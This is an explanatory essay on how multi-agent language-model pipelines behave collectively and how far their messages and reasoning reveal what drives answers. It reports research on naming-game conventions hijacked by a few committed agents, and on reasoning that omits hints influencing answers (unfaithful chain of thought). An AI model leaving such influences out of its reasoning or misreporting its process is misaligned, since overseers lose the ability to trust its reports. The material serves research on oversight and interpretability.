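The table above shows this for three members. Two calls accept "randomised", two accept "placebo arm", and two accept "not both". A procedure that treats members and propositions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them and has to take a side on everything, the group also contradicts itself, because it holds that the study was not randomised, had no placebo arm, and had both features.

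A developer therefore has to overrule the majority on either the verdict or one of the premises. Most would probably overrule it on the verdict and let the votes on the premises decide. Asking for probabilities can avoid the contradiction. If each call in the table is certain of its answers, the averages are 67% for "randomised", 67% for "placebo arm" and 33% for "both", which are consistent with one another. But the contradiction returns if the code then reports everything above 50% as true and everything below it as false.

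The choice of approach can noticeably affect accuracy. Suppose a study is randomised and has a placebo arm, and each call answers each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The premise-driven approach then gives the right verdict about 80% of the time, and the conclusion-driven approach about 70%. If the study is randomised but has no placebo arm, the conclusion-driven approach is right slightly more often, 93% of the time against 91%.

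An observer can see all of this. The trace contains all the votes, the code contains the rule, and a designer could have predicted the conflict before running anything. But asking a member to justify the result is a poor way to understand it. In the employees' case, nobody could honestly argue for the sacrifice, because the reason for it lies in the counting rule and not in anyone's judgement.

### Networks that persuade one another

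The three calls vote without seeing each other's answers. In many groups the members talk first, which can change what each believes. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins used simulated communities of small neural networks to explore how patterns of communication affect a group.

Hutchins used constraint satisfaction networks, in which each node stands for a belief and its activation represents how strongly the network holds that belief. Positive links join beliefs that support each other, and negative links join beliefs that conflict. Activation spreads along the links until the nodes' activations stop changing. Smart, Sycara and Richardson illustrate this with a sore throat in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model*. Swollen lymph nodes support a diagnosis of bacterial infection, a fever counts against it, and the bacterial and viral diagnoses suppress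 each other, so the network tends to settle on one of them.

A network like this already has some confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against an initial interpretation. Once one diagnosis is ahead, it weakens its rival and the beliefs that support the rival. According to Hutchins, an isolated network's interpretation depends on how its beliefs are linked, what evidence it receives, and how active they are at the start. Networks that differ in any of these can settle on different interpretations of the same situation.

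Hutchins let the networks communicate by allowing the activation in one to influence the others, and he called the strength of this influence persuasiveness. When he restarted the same community with higher and higher persuasiveness, the networks moved faster and in groups towards the available interpretations, some to one and some to another, and then responded only a little to further evidence. According to Smart and colleagues' summary of the work, networks that communicated from the outset developed extreme confirmation bias, usually worse than that of isolated networks.

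A much simpler model than Hutchins's, invented here for illustration, shows how this can happen. Five lookouts are trying to tell whether a distant ship is approaching or moving away, and all of them start out believing that it is moving away. Each gives a weight of 1 to their own current opinion and a weight of w to the opinion of each colleague. A lookout will switch only if the evidence that the ship is approaching, e, outweighs all of these together:

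e > 1 + 4w

Suppose each lookout receives evidence with a strength of 2. If they can't communicate, w is 0 and the evidence only has to exceed 1, so all five change their minds. If w is 0.5, the evidence has to exceed 3, so nobody changes their mind. The evidence and the weight each lookout gives their own opinion are the same in both cases. The difference is that each lookout now treats four colleagues' opinions as four extra reasons to think the ship is moving away, although all five opinions may come from the same first impression.

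Hutchins thought that a community linked tightly enough to form a single mind, such as one imagined by Isaac Asimov, would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual. He said only "Perhaps" when asked whether communication among real people could ever be rich enough to cause this. He cited a 1982 study by Buckhout in which groups of witnesses jointly described a crime suspect. The joint descriptions were more complete than the individual reports, but they also contained significantly more errors in which the witnesses added wrong or stereotyped details.

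Keeping members apart preserves a range of interpretations, but someone then has to combine those interpretations. Hutchins considered groups in which one member has the authority to decide. If that member hears nothing from the others, their interpretations have no effect on the group's decision. Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which the correct interpretation arose within the group but never reached the person in charge. In another arrangement, the deciding member hears from all the others, but they do not hear from each other. The deciding member's interpretation then follows the overall weight of what the others report, and can change as their views change.

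The second arrangement is close to a lead agent with subagents that work in separate contexts. This suggests a reason to restrict context apart from faithful reasoning, because subagents that can't read each other's early guesses can't converge by copying them. But the subagents may still vary less than Hutchins's networks. If they all use the same model, they share what it learned in training and differ only in their contexts and the randomness of their outputs.

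These simulations show that richer communication can make a group worse at using evidence. They do not show how often this happens among people or language models, which are far more complicated than a few linked beliefs. An observer with a good trace would have a reasonable chance of catching the problem. The observer could see confidence rising without new evidence, and could check how many of the agreeing members had looked at the evidence themselves. They could also rerun the same calls without the messages between them to test whether communication was responsible.

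### A naming game for language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports a group tendency that is harder to predict. The experiment uses the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a convention.

At each step, the program picks two agents at random and asks each to choose a name from a list of single letters. Each agent gains 100 points if the two choices match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt includes its own choices, its partners' choices and the scores from its last five interactions. The prompt describes a game with one other player and does not mention a population, so no agent has any reason to aim for a convention that everyone shares.

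Such conventions emerged anyway. The researchers tested populations of 24 agents. Each population ran on a single model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Meta's Llama 2, 3 or 3.1. When agents chose among ten letters, several letters were about equally popular at first, then one spread until every agent chose it every time. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters.

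Some letters won much more often than others, even though all the letters are equally good. In some cases this reflected the preferences of individual agents. When the whole alphabet was available, for example, the populations settled on A, which single agents overwhelmingly chose even with no history. The program shuffled the list for every agent at every step, so the order of the letters could not explain the results.

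The researchers also gave agents a choice between only the letters Q and M, with an empty history, and collected 10,000 first choices from most of the models. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference, but in 40 complete games per model, the populations favoured one of the two letters.

To find out where this came from, Ashery and colleagues measured what a single Llama 3.1 agent does after every likely short history. On its first move, it chose M 50.8% of the time. After one interaction, it nearly always repeated a letter that had succeeded and switched after a failure. Across the four possible histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time on average, still statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third move, it chose M 56.3% of the time.

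Their figures for the third move can be arranged so that each row compares two histories that are identical except that Q and M have changed places:

| Last two interactions | Chance of choosing M if the last partner chose M | Chance of choosing Q if the last partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Success, failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failure, success | 100.0% | 99.6% |
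| Success, success | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M has the advantage in every row, whereas an agent with no preference between the letters would have the same figure in both columns. The gap is by far the largest after two failures, when an agent usually follows a partner who chose M but follows a partner who chose Q less than half the time. This small advantage then grows, because agents repeat choices that have produced a match, and M becomes more likely to produce one as more agents choose it.

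So the agents do have a preference, but it appears only with certain histories, which an agent acquires only by playing with others. The researchers conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in individual models. This seems right, but their measurements suggest that testing one agent with the eight histories in the table would have revealed the preference without running a population.

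### How a few agents can change the convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a population's convention is. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only successful choices of one letter. They then added committed agents, which always chose the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that would make all the others switch.

In experiments with people, about 25% of a group has been enough to overturn a convention of this kind. For the language models, the threshold depended on both the model and the letter. Populations gave up the weaker letter more easily than the stronger one, which is the letter that usually wins when a game starts from scratch. A single committed agent out of 48 (2%) was enough in a Llama 3 population, while a Llama 2 population needed 16 out of 24 (67%). Llama 3.1 populations that started with the weaker letter abandoned it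 without any committed agents.

An attacker who controls one agent may therefore be able to change what all the others do. In the trace, a committed agent is easy to spot at first because it keeps choosing a letter that loses points. Once the others have followed, its choices look like everyone else's, and only the earlier records show where the change began. But no one could have predicted from these records whether one such agent would be harmless or would be enough to convert the whole population.

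### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that results like these may reflect the models' training data. Researchers have written about the naming game for decades, and a model that recognises the game may be reproducing the published outcome. If so, the agents' agreement would be weak evidence that language models develop conventions of their own.

Ashery and colleagues took some precautions against this in the original experiment. They reworded the prompt in two other styles and replaced the letters with random six-character strings, choosing ones for which the model had almost no initial preference. The populations still agreed, and still favoured one string over the other. The researchers also pointed out that the published game has no correct answer to remember, because its rules treat every name alike. In a later reply to Barrie and Törnberg, they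 accepted that contamination could spoil some experiments with groups of models. They argued, however, that it does not rule out genuine self-organisation, and that the dynamics differ between models.

The random strings are good evidence against the suggestion that models had memorised which name wins. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that models recognise a coordination game and know that players in such games tend to copy what works, because the prompt still states the rewards for matching, whatever the labels. That possibility somewhat weakens the claim that conventions emerged spontaneously.

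The objection that models may already know how the game usually ends is much weaker against the finding about collective bias, because that knowledge would not lead an agent to follow a partner who chose M more readily than one who chose Q. That preference presumably comes from training in some way, as everything a model does must, but this does not make it easier to notice. Further training to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause. In a test with two random strings, a version of Llama 3.1 without that training chose them about equally often at first but showed a strong bias by the second move.

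A more serious limitation is that the game does not much resemble ordinary work. The agents choose between meaningless labels, meet at random, and are rewarded only for matching. In a pipeline that extracts data from medical papers, there is usually a right answer, and a check against the paper could correct calls that got it wrong. The result is more relevant where several options are equally acceptable, such as variable names or file formats, or where nobody can check the answer. All four models are also old, and the favoured letters and thresholds varied so much among them that the figures are a poor guide to current models.

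### What a reader of every message would have missed

A person reading the full trace of one naming game could easily see which letters each agent had encountered, watch M overtake Q, and explain most individual choices by the simple rule of repeating successes and switching after failures. Each agent also gave a reason for its choice. But the prompt deliberately asked for the reason after the choice, so the written reasons could not have influenced the choices.

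The same reader would probably not suspect any bias towards M, because one of the two letters has to win and M would win a fair game half the time. The bias shows up only over repeated games. Even if M won every time, it would take six games to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, since five wins in a row for the same letter would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If a company runs its pipeline only once on each task, an observer might never have several comparable runs to count.

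The alternative is to test a single agent on many histories, which works well for a game this small. With two letters, each interaction can go four ways, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories of five interactions, and Ashery and colleagues measured the agents' choices for all of them. With ten letters, each interaction can go 100 ways, and there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible histories. The researchers therefore traced the bias to its source only in the two-letter game. In a pipeline whose calls exchange paragraphs, there are too many possible contexts to list, so a developer would have to collect contexts from real runs and vary them one detail at a time, for instance by swapping the names of two options and checking whether the answer changes.

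## How can collective structure among language models be measured?

The bias towards M in the naming game became visible only when researchers counted the results of many games. Information theory offers more general ways to test a group's records for structure that is hard to see by reading them. Researchers can use it to measure *synergy*, the information about an outcome that several parts provide together but none provides alone.

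### Information that exists only in combination

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and 0 bits if the answer is certain. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X.

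Suppose A and B are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| A | B | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Someone who knows only that A is 0 still has to guess the answer, because B is as likely to be 0 as 1. So A alone gives 0 bits about the answer, and so does B alone. Together they determine the answer, which gives 1 bit of information, all of it synergy.

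*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a practical version. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If each agent reports only its estimate of the chance that the connectors match, both correctly say 50% whatever they have seen, so combining the estimates doesn't help determine whether the order was right. In a slightly harder task that also involved capacity and temperature, a system that combined such estimates got 44 of 60 cases right. A final model call that received the agents' underlying facts instead got all 60 right. The tasks were synthetic, but the same mistake would be easy to make in a real pipeline whose calls pass on only their confidence scores.

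Most cases are less clear-cut than exclusive-or. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a method that splits the total into four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, and unique information from only one of them. The ordinary mutual informations give only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of one of the parts, and they disagree about which definition is best.

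The choice of definition can matter even in tiny examples. Suppose Y is "yes" only if A and B are both 1. Together, A and B give 0.81 bits of information about Y, and each alone gives 0.31. A common definition takes the smaller of the two individual amounts as the redundancy, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Another definition, which Riedl and Rosas also work through, counts only what someone could reveal about Y without revealing anything about A or B individually, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy. So a figure for a group's synergy means little unless the definition is given.

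### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of agents playing a guessing game that psychologists had used with people. In each round, ten agents choose a whole number each from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages, see one another's guesses or find out how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

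The prompt told every agent to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible. This is an excellent strategy for one player but a poor one for a group. Here is what would happen if three agents all followed it exactly, rounding down, with a target of 40:

| Round | Each agent guesses | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | too low |
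| 3 | 18 | 54 | too high |
| 4 | 15 | 45 | too high |
| 5 | 13 | 39 | too low |
| 6 | 14 | 42 | too high |

Each agent now has evidence that 13 is too low and 14 is too high. If they all keep switching between the two, the total will alternate between 39 and 42 forever. To reach 40, one of them has to guess 14 while the other two stay at 13, but they all have the same information and follow the same rule, so they all make the same guess. Riedl simulated simple agents like these and found that they generally succeeded only when the target was divisible by the number of players.

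People often solve the problem by having some players keep the same guess. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared human and model groups in a version of the game, using models that are now old. In games where players learned how far off the total was, 19% of the people in large groups kept the same guess throughout, but no language model did. Copies of the same model sometimes gave identical guesses, and mixing different models made the guesses more varied without improving the results.

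### The practical criterion

One of Riedl's tests, the practical criterion, compares how well the group's current error predicts its later error with how well the individual guesses do:

S(ℓ) = I(V(t); V(t+ℓ)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+ℓ))

- V(t) is the group's error in round t, meaning the total of the guesses minus the target.
- Xₖ(t) is agent k's guess in that round minus an equal share of the target. With ten agents and a target of 200, a guess of 23 counts as +3.
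- ℓ is the number of rounds to look ahead, which is one in the main analysis.
- Σₖ means adding up the terms for all the agents.

Riedl binned each quantity as low or high and estimated the mutual information from the rounds of a single run. A positive score means that the whole provides more information about its own future than the parts provide separately, added together.

The three agents stuck at 13 and 14 would score −2. Their error alternates perfectly, so it gives 1 bit about the next error, but each agent's guess also alternates and gives the same 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 3 = −2. Two agents would get a positive score if their bits each looked random from round to round but differed in every odd round and matched in every even one. If V is whether the bits differ, V predicts its own next value perfectly and neither agent's bit alone predicts it at all, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0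 = 1.

A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts the same information once for every agent that has it, which can hide real synergy. A positive score can also mislead. In the guessing game, the group's error determines the feedback that every agent receives. If the total is too high, most agents will lower their guesses, and the next total may well be too low. The error can therefore predict the next error even if no agent considers the others, while any one of the ten guesses carries little information about the total. Riedl and Rosas warn that when the subtracted terms are close to zero, a positive score reflects the group-level signal and not synergy.

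### What the groups did

The main experiment had 600 runs with GPT-4.1, 200 in each of three conditions. The plain prompt explained only the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust to complement them.

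Riedl shuffled the order of each run's rounds in short blocks, then compared the original run with the shuffled versions. The table gives p-values for whether scores in each condition tended to be higher than this baseline; a low value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
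| What three agents jointly predict about the next error | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| What three agents add to the best pair among them | 0.026, with a very small gain | gain near zero | gain near zero |

All three conditions passed the first test, but only the groups told to think about other agents settled into a stable pattern, in which the guesses of a few agents helped to predict the group's next error. The last row shows that this pattern did not depend on combining three agents, because the best pair predicted nearly as much as three did. Riedl's explanation is that the agents all receive the same feedback and align with it, which makes the group predictable without any elaborate structure.

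The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had more of both (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a shared aim and members who do different things.

Results were mixed for four other models, each tested with 100 runs per condition. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents rarely solved the task. On the practical criterion, a joint test across all of a model's runs was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash (p = 0.66), even though Gemini's groups found the target most often. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops because one number had been too low and the next number up had been too high. The loops stopped after Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering.

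### What the joint test shows

When the GPT-4.1 runs were tested individually on the practical criterion, about 3.5% of them (about 21 of 600) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 expected by chance. But the joint test across all 600 runs gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

These results are compatible because many runs with weak evidence for the same effect can together provide very strong evidence. Riedl used Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all the runs. If there were no effect, each run would contribute 2 on average, for a total of about 1,200. If every run had a p-value of exactly 0.2, none would be significant alone, but each would contribute 3.2, and the total would be about 1,930, far more than chance could plausibly produce.

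The joint test is therefore evidence that the runs as a collection differ from their shuffled versions. It does not show that a typical group had much synergy, and it can't identify which groups did. After Riedl removed time trends, the median score was only 0.07 bits above the baseline, and more than a quarter of the runs were below it.

A baseline that is slightly wrong for every run would also produce many weak hints in the same direction. Shuffling removes some of the back-and-forth that the feedback creates, so real runs could differ from shuffled ones without any coordination between agents. Riedl checked for this by subtracting the behaviour of the simple binary-search agents. The practical criterion stayed positive, but only the groups told to think about others passed a separate test of synergy between pairs when it used three bins instead of two (p = 0.025). Those groups were also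 the only ones to pass the practical criterion when Riedl used just the first ten rounds.

Short runs make collective structure harder to measure because estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high on average. Three agents with two bins each have eight joint states, but a run of 15 rounds has only 14 transitions between rounds. Even if the agents' guesses were unrelated to the next error, a simple estimate would be roughly a third of a bit, out of a possible 1. Riedl used several corrections, but they can't supply the missing data.

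The best-supported finding is the difference between prompts. Riedl assigned the conditions at random and analysed them in the same way, so a flawed baseline is less likely to explain why the behaviour of three agents jointly predicted the next error in one condition but not in the other two. The experiment is weak evidence about pipelines whose calls exchange paragraphs of text, because it used one game in which agents influenced each other only through shared feedback of "too high" or "too low", and the prompt that produced the effect asked them to complement the group.

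### Synergy is not opacity

A group can have synergy and still be doing something its observers can follow. Riedl calculated synergy from a complete record of the guesses and feedback, and the agents' written reasoning was also available. One agent's reasoning was that others might choose 4 or 5 and someone else 7 or 8, so it would stay with 6. A reader could go through a run round by round and see how the group reached its total.

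Synergy does not necessarily make a system opaque. Exclusive-or is as synergistic as a system can be, and it is easy to understand. Ordinary prose also has synergy without being opaque. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, examined 325 claims in student essays, each supported by two premises. They used a language model to estimate how much the premises helped to predict the wording of the claim, and found an average of 0.32 bits of synergy per token.

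A system can also be opaque without synergy. If ten copies of a model always give the same answer for reasons nobody understands, they provide only redundant information about that answer.

Synergy does show that examining the agents one at a time is not enough. This is a measurable form of Wentworth's point about logic gates. An observer who suspects that the important information is in combinations of agents has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to check among ten agents, and 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three among a hundred. So even if the trace contains all the data, the observer still needs some idea of where to look.

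Finding the right combination would not explain how the agents produced the pattern, either. Riedl and Rosas stress that synergy describes behaviour, and that a pattern involving many agents can come from a simpler mechanism. To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to change something, such as a prompt or which agents are in the group, and observe how the pattern responds.

### Measures for less artificial tasks

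Text is harder to sort into bins than numbers from 0 to 50, so Goodall and colleagues measure how much better a language model predicts one person's words when it can see another's. In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the persuader's words gave 1.70 bits per token of information about the other person's replies, while the replies gave 0.05 bits per token about the persuader's words. The same method could be used on the messages in a pipeline.

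*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) measures something similar between two models. A small model summarised long patient records, and a much larger one could ask it follow-up questions. The summaries carried more information after a second round of questions, but a third round added nothing. A developer could use this kind of measurement to find a step that loses too much information, without waiting for wrong answers.

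Other researchers have measured influence instead of synergy. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, first tested how far an agent moves its opinion towards that of a single neighbour. DeepSeek's model moved 43% of the way and Anthropic's Claude only 15%. But when six copies of a model held a written discussion, the Claude agents converged and the DeepSeek agents stayed far apart. Yang then tested how a single agent responds to a whole group's written arguments. This did predict which groups would converge, with a correlation of magnitude 0.70 across 16 models. As in the naming game, researchers could learn about the group from one agent, provided they tested it in the situation it would face in the group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that when agents see only their own contacts, their actions may depend on how many of those contacts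 have already adopted a behaviour, so such tests would need to vary that number.

Yang also checks whether agreement comes from discussion by starting the same group from several different average opinions. If the agents are averaging their views, the final opinion should depend on where they started. It did on debatable questions such as remote work. But on whether the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved strongly towards the answer the model already favoured, wherever they started. Someone who saw only one such run might think the discussion produced a conclusion that every member would have reached alone.

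The word "synergy" can also refer to performance. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions from standard benchmarks and then vote. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they would have achieved by adopting the right answer whenever at least one member had it. This standard is demanding, but the transcripts suggest that teams missed it because members tended to compromise with the expert instead of deferring, even when told who the expert was. Such a team lacks synergy in this sense, but its members' messages might still contain plenty of synergy in the information-theoretic sense.

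Some measures describe only who interacts with whom. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, studied the records of 174,458 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They scored how equally members took part in each discussion. The average was 0.41, compared with 0.69 for people meeting face to face at a conference. Most discussions consisted of one prominent agent and commenters who did not interact with each other.

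Lu and colleagues also ran controlled discussions with 22 models and found that structural scores were practically the same for every model when the rules about who talks to whom were fixed. Those rules largely determine the scores. But the share of agents that adopted a proposed norm ranged from almost none in some groups to almost all in others. A developer therefore can't predict much about how agents will behave from how they are connected, and still has to examine what they write to one another.

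## Do the messages between steps show what produced the answer?

The messages in a pipeline are a good guide to its behaviour only if they reflect what produced the answer. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about this in *Conversable Complexity*. They work in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in computer programs, robots and chemical systems. Researchers there usually have to choose between parts they can understand and parts that can do a lot. In a cellular automaton, for example, each cell on a grid follows a small lookup table that anyone can check, but a single cell does very little.

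Najarro and colleagues think groups of language model agents avoid this choice. Each agent is complicated and opaque inside, but the agents communicate in ordinary language, so an observer can read what they write and ask them why they did something. In this view, a researcher can directly watch a group form a norm instead of inferring it from low-level data.

### Six channels, and a warning

Najarro and colleagues list six channels through which an observer can study an agent. They took four from an earlier classification of methods for studying single models, and added the agentic and stigmergic channels. (Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment.) The last column applies each channel to the placebo pipeline's mistake about the identical bottles.

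| Channel | What the observer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Looks for regularities in many inputs and outputs | Count how often the blinding check answers "yes" |
| Attributional | Finds which parts of the input or the model caused an output | Delete the sentence about the bottles and rerun |
| Concept-based | Finds internal features that each track one concept | Look for a feature that responds to blinding |
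| Mechanistic | Traces the internal circuit behind a computation | Follow how the model gets from the bottles to its answer |
| Agentic | Reads the model's reasoning or asks it to explain | Ask how participants could have told |
| Stigmergic | Studies files, tool calls and other traces that agents leave | Read the stored description of each arm |

Developers who use a model through an online service normally have no access to its internals, so they can't use the concept-based and mechanistic channels. The claim that groups of agents are unusually easy to read therefore depends mostly on the agentic and stigmergic channels.

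The traces that agents leave behind can be very informative. In one simulated town of agents, researchers traced how news had spread by reading the agents' stored memories. But messages can be readable and still leave out a cause. In the naming game, the agents' stated reasons never revealed the group's bias towards M.

Najarro and colleagues warn that self-reports "can be deceptive or incomplete", and recommend checking them against other channels. The term "agentic interpretability" comes from *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which uses it more specifically for a model that tracks what a person understands over a long conversation and adapts its explanations to suit. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept that this approach may miss important behaviour and is a poor fit for high-stakes work with models that might deceive.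 For that work, they prefer methods that examine a model's internals, perhaps while questioning it, so that a false explanation would have to stay consistent with what the researchers could see.

A self-report can also be wrong without deception. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make choices that followed the randomly generated preferences of 100 characters, then compared the models' descriptions of those preferences with their behaviour. Partway through training, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.82 for its decisions but only about 0.25 for the faithfulness of its descriptions. Later, the scores rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. So an agent may do its job well and still describe inaccurately how it does it.

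### An early test of separate contexts

Ought expected splitting a task between separate calls to make the written steps more faithful, but did not test whether changing the steps changed the answers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their coauthor Lanham had proposed overseeing models through their written reasoning.

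They compared three ways of answering a multiple-choice question, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore:

- With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model thinks step by step and then answers, all in one context.
- With chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them, but still in one context.
- With factored decomposition, one call writes the subquestions and separate calls answer them. One call is asked only when The Shins formed, and another only when Paramore formed. A final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers.

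The researchers used an early Claude model and 300 questions from each of four datasets. In the first faithfulness test, they cut the reasoning off after each step to see how soon the model would give its eventual answer. If the model needs only the first step or two, it probably isn't relying on the rest. Next, they planted a mistake in one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. Finally, they added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answers.

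| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher is more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions was enough to produce most of the gain on planted mistakes, but the other two tests improved only with separate contexts. When the model wrote subquestions in a single context, the user's suggestion misled it more than it did with ordinary reasoning, even though the result looked more methodical.

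Another source of bias made much less difference. When the researchers made "A" the correct answer in all the worked examples, none of the three methods lost more than 3 points.

Factored decomposition was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought, which is about 50 more errors on the 1,200 questions, a 30% increase. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes generated the same unanswerable subquestion again.

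The suggestion still lowered factored decomposition's score by 9.2 points, probably because the contexts were only partly separate. The calls that answered subquestions did not include the original question, but the calls that wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer did. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the final call could ignore answers that conflicted with its bias. In some runs, the subquestions supported more than one option, and the model picked one without giving a reason.

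The planted-mistake test is also flawed because a model that notices and corrects the mistake will keep its answer, and so will look as if it had ignored the reasoning. Current models are much better at noticing mistakes, so the same test might now make their reasoning seem less faithful than it is. The 2023 experiment is still useful for comparing three arrangements of the same model, but its percentages are a poor guide to any model in use today.

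### Hints that models don't mention

Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to describe what influences their answers more often than other models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue in its prompt 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training.

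Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues got less encouraging results, which Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

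Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had no clear link to model size.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier figure. Young thinks the increase came from more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement, and possibly changes to the online version of the model. A second method of classifying Young's cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. The safest conclusion is that models often mention what influenced them, but it is also common for them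 to leave it out.

The type of hint also made a large difference. Most of the hints have close equivalents in a pipeline, which the last column suggests:

| Hint in the experiment | Acknowledged | Possible equivalent in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | A call retries a step and sees its previous answer |
| An expert professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | A lead agent includes its own guess in the instructions |
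| A metadata tag contains the answer | 69.9% | A document has leftover labels from an earlier review |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | A coding agent can see the tests |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | An agent finds a file it should not have opened |

The models were least likely to mention their own earlier answers and the opinions of experts, and messages like these are common in ordinary pipelines. This is some reason to worry, although the experiment didn't test messages from other agents.

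The figure for earlier answers is probably too low. Those hints produced only 650 switches in 5,976 attempts, and answers from online services vary a little even when nothing has changed. If 6% of the answers would have changed anyway, and a third of those changes were to the hinted option, then about 120 of the 650 switches were not caused by the hint. Leaving them out would raise the rate to about 44%, still the lowest in the table.

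Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords. The reasoning referred to the hint about 87.5% of the time, and the final answer only 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young's description of this as the models suppressing what they know seems too strong, because the prompt asked them only to select one option. In a pipeline, though, a call often passes on its answer without its reasoning, so neither the next call nor a person who read only the messages would have any sign that a hint was involved.

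So a developer should store each call's reasoning as well as its output, but this isn't always possible. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that companies may withhold the raw reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They suggest giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers, but that would not help most pipeline developers.

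Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies on standard questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length did this less but were not entirely faithful.

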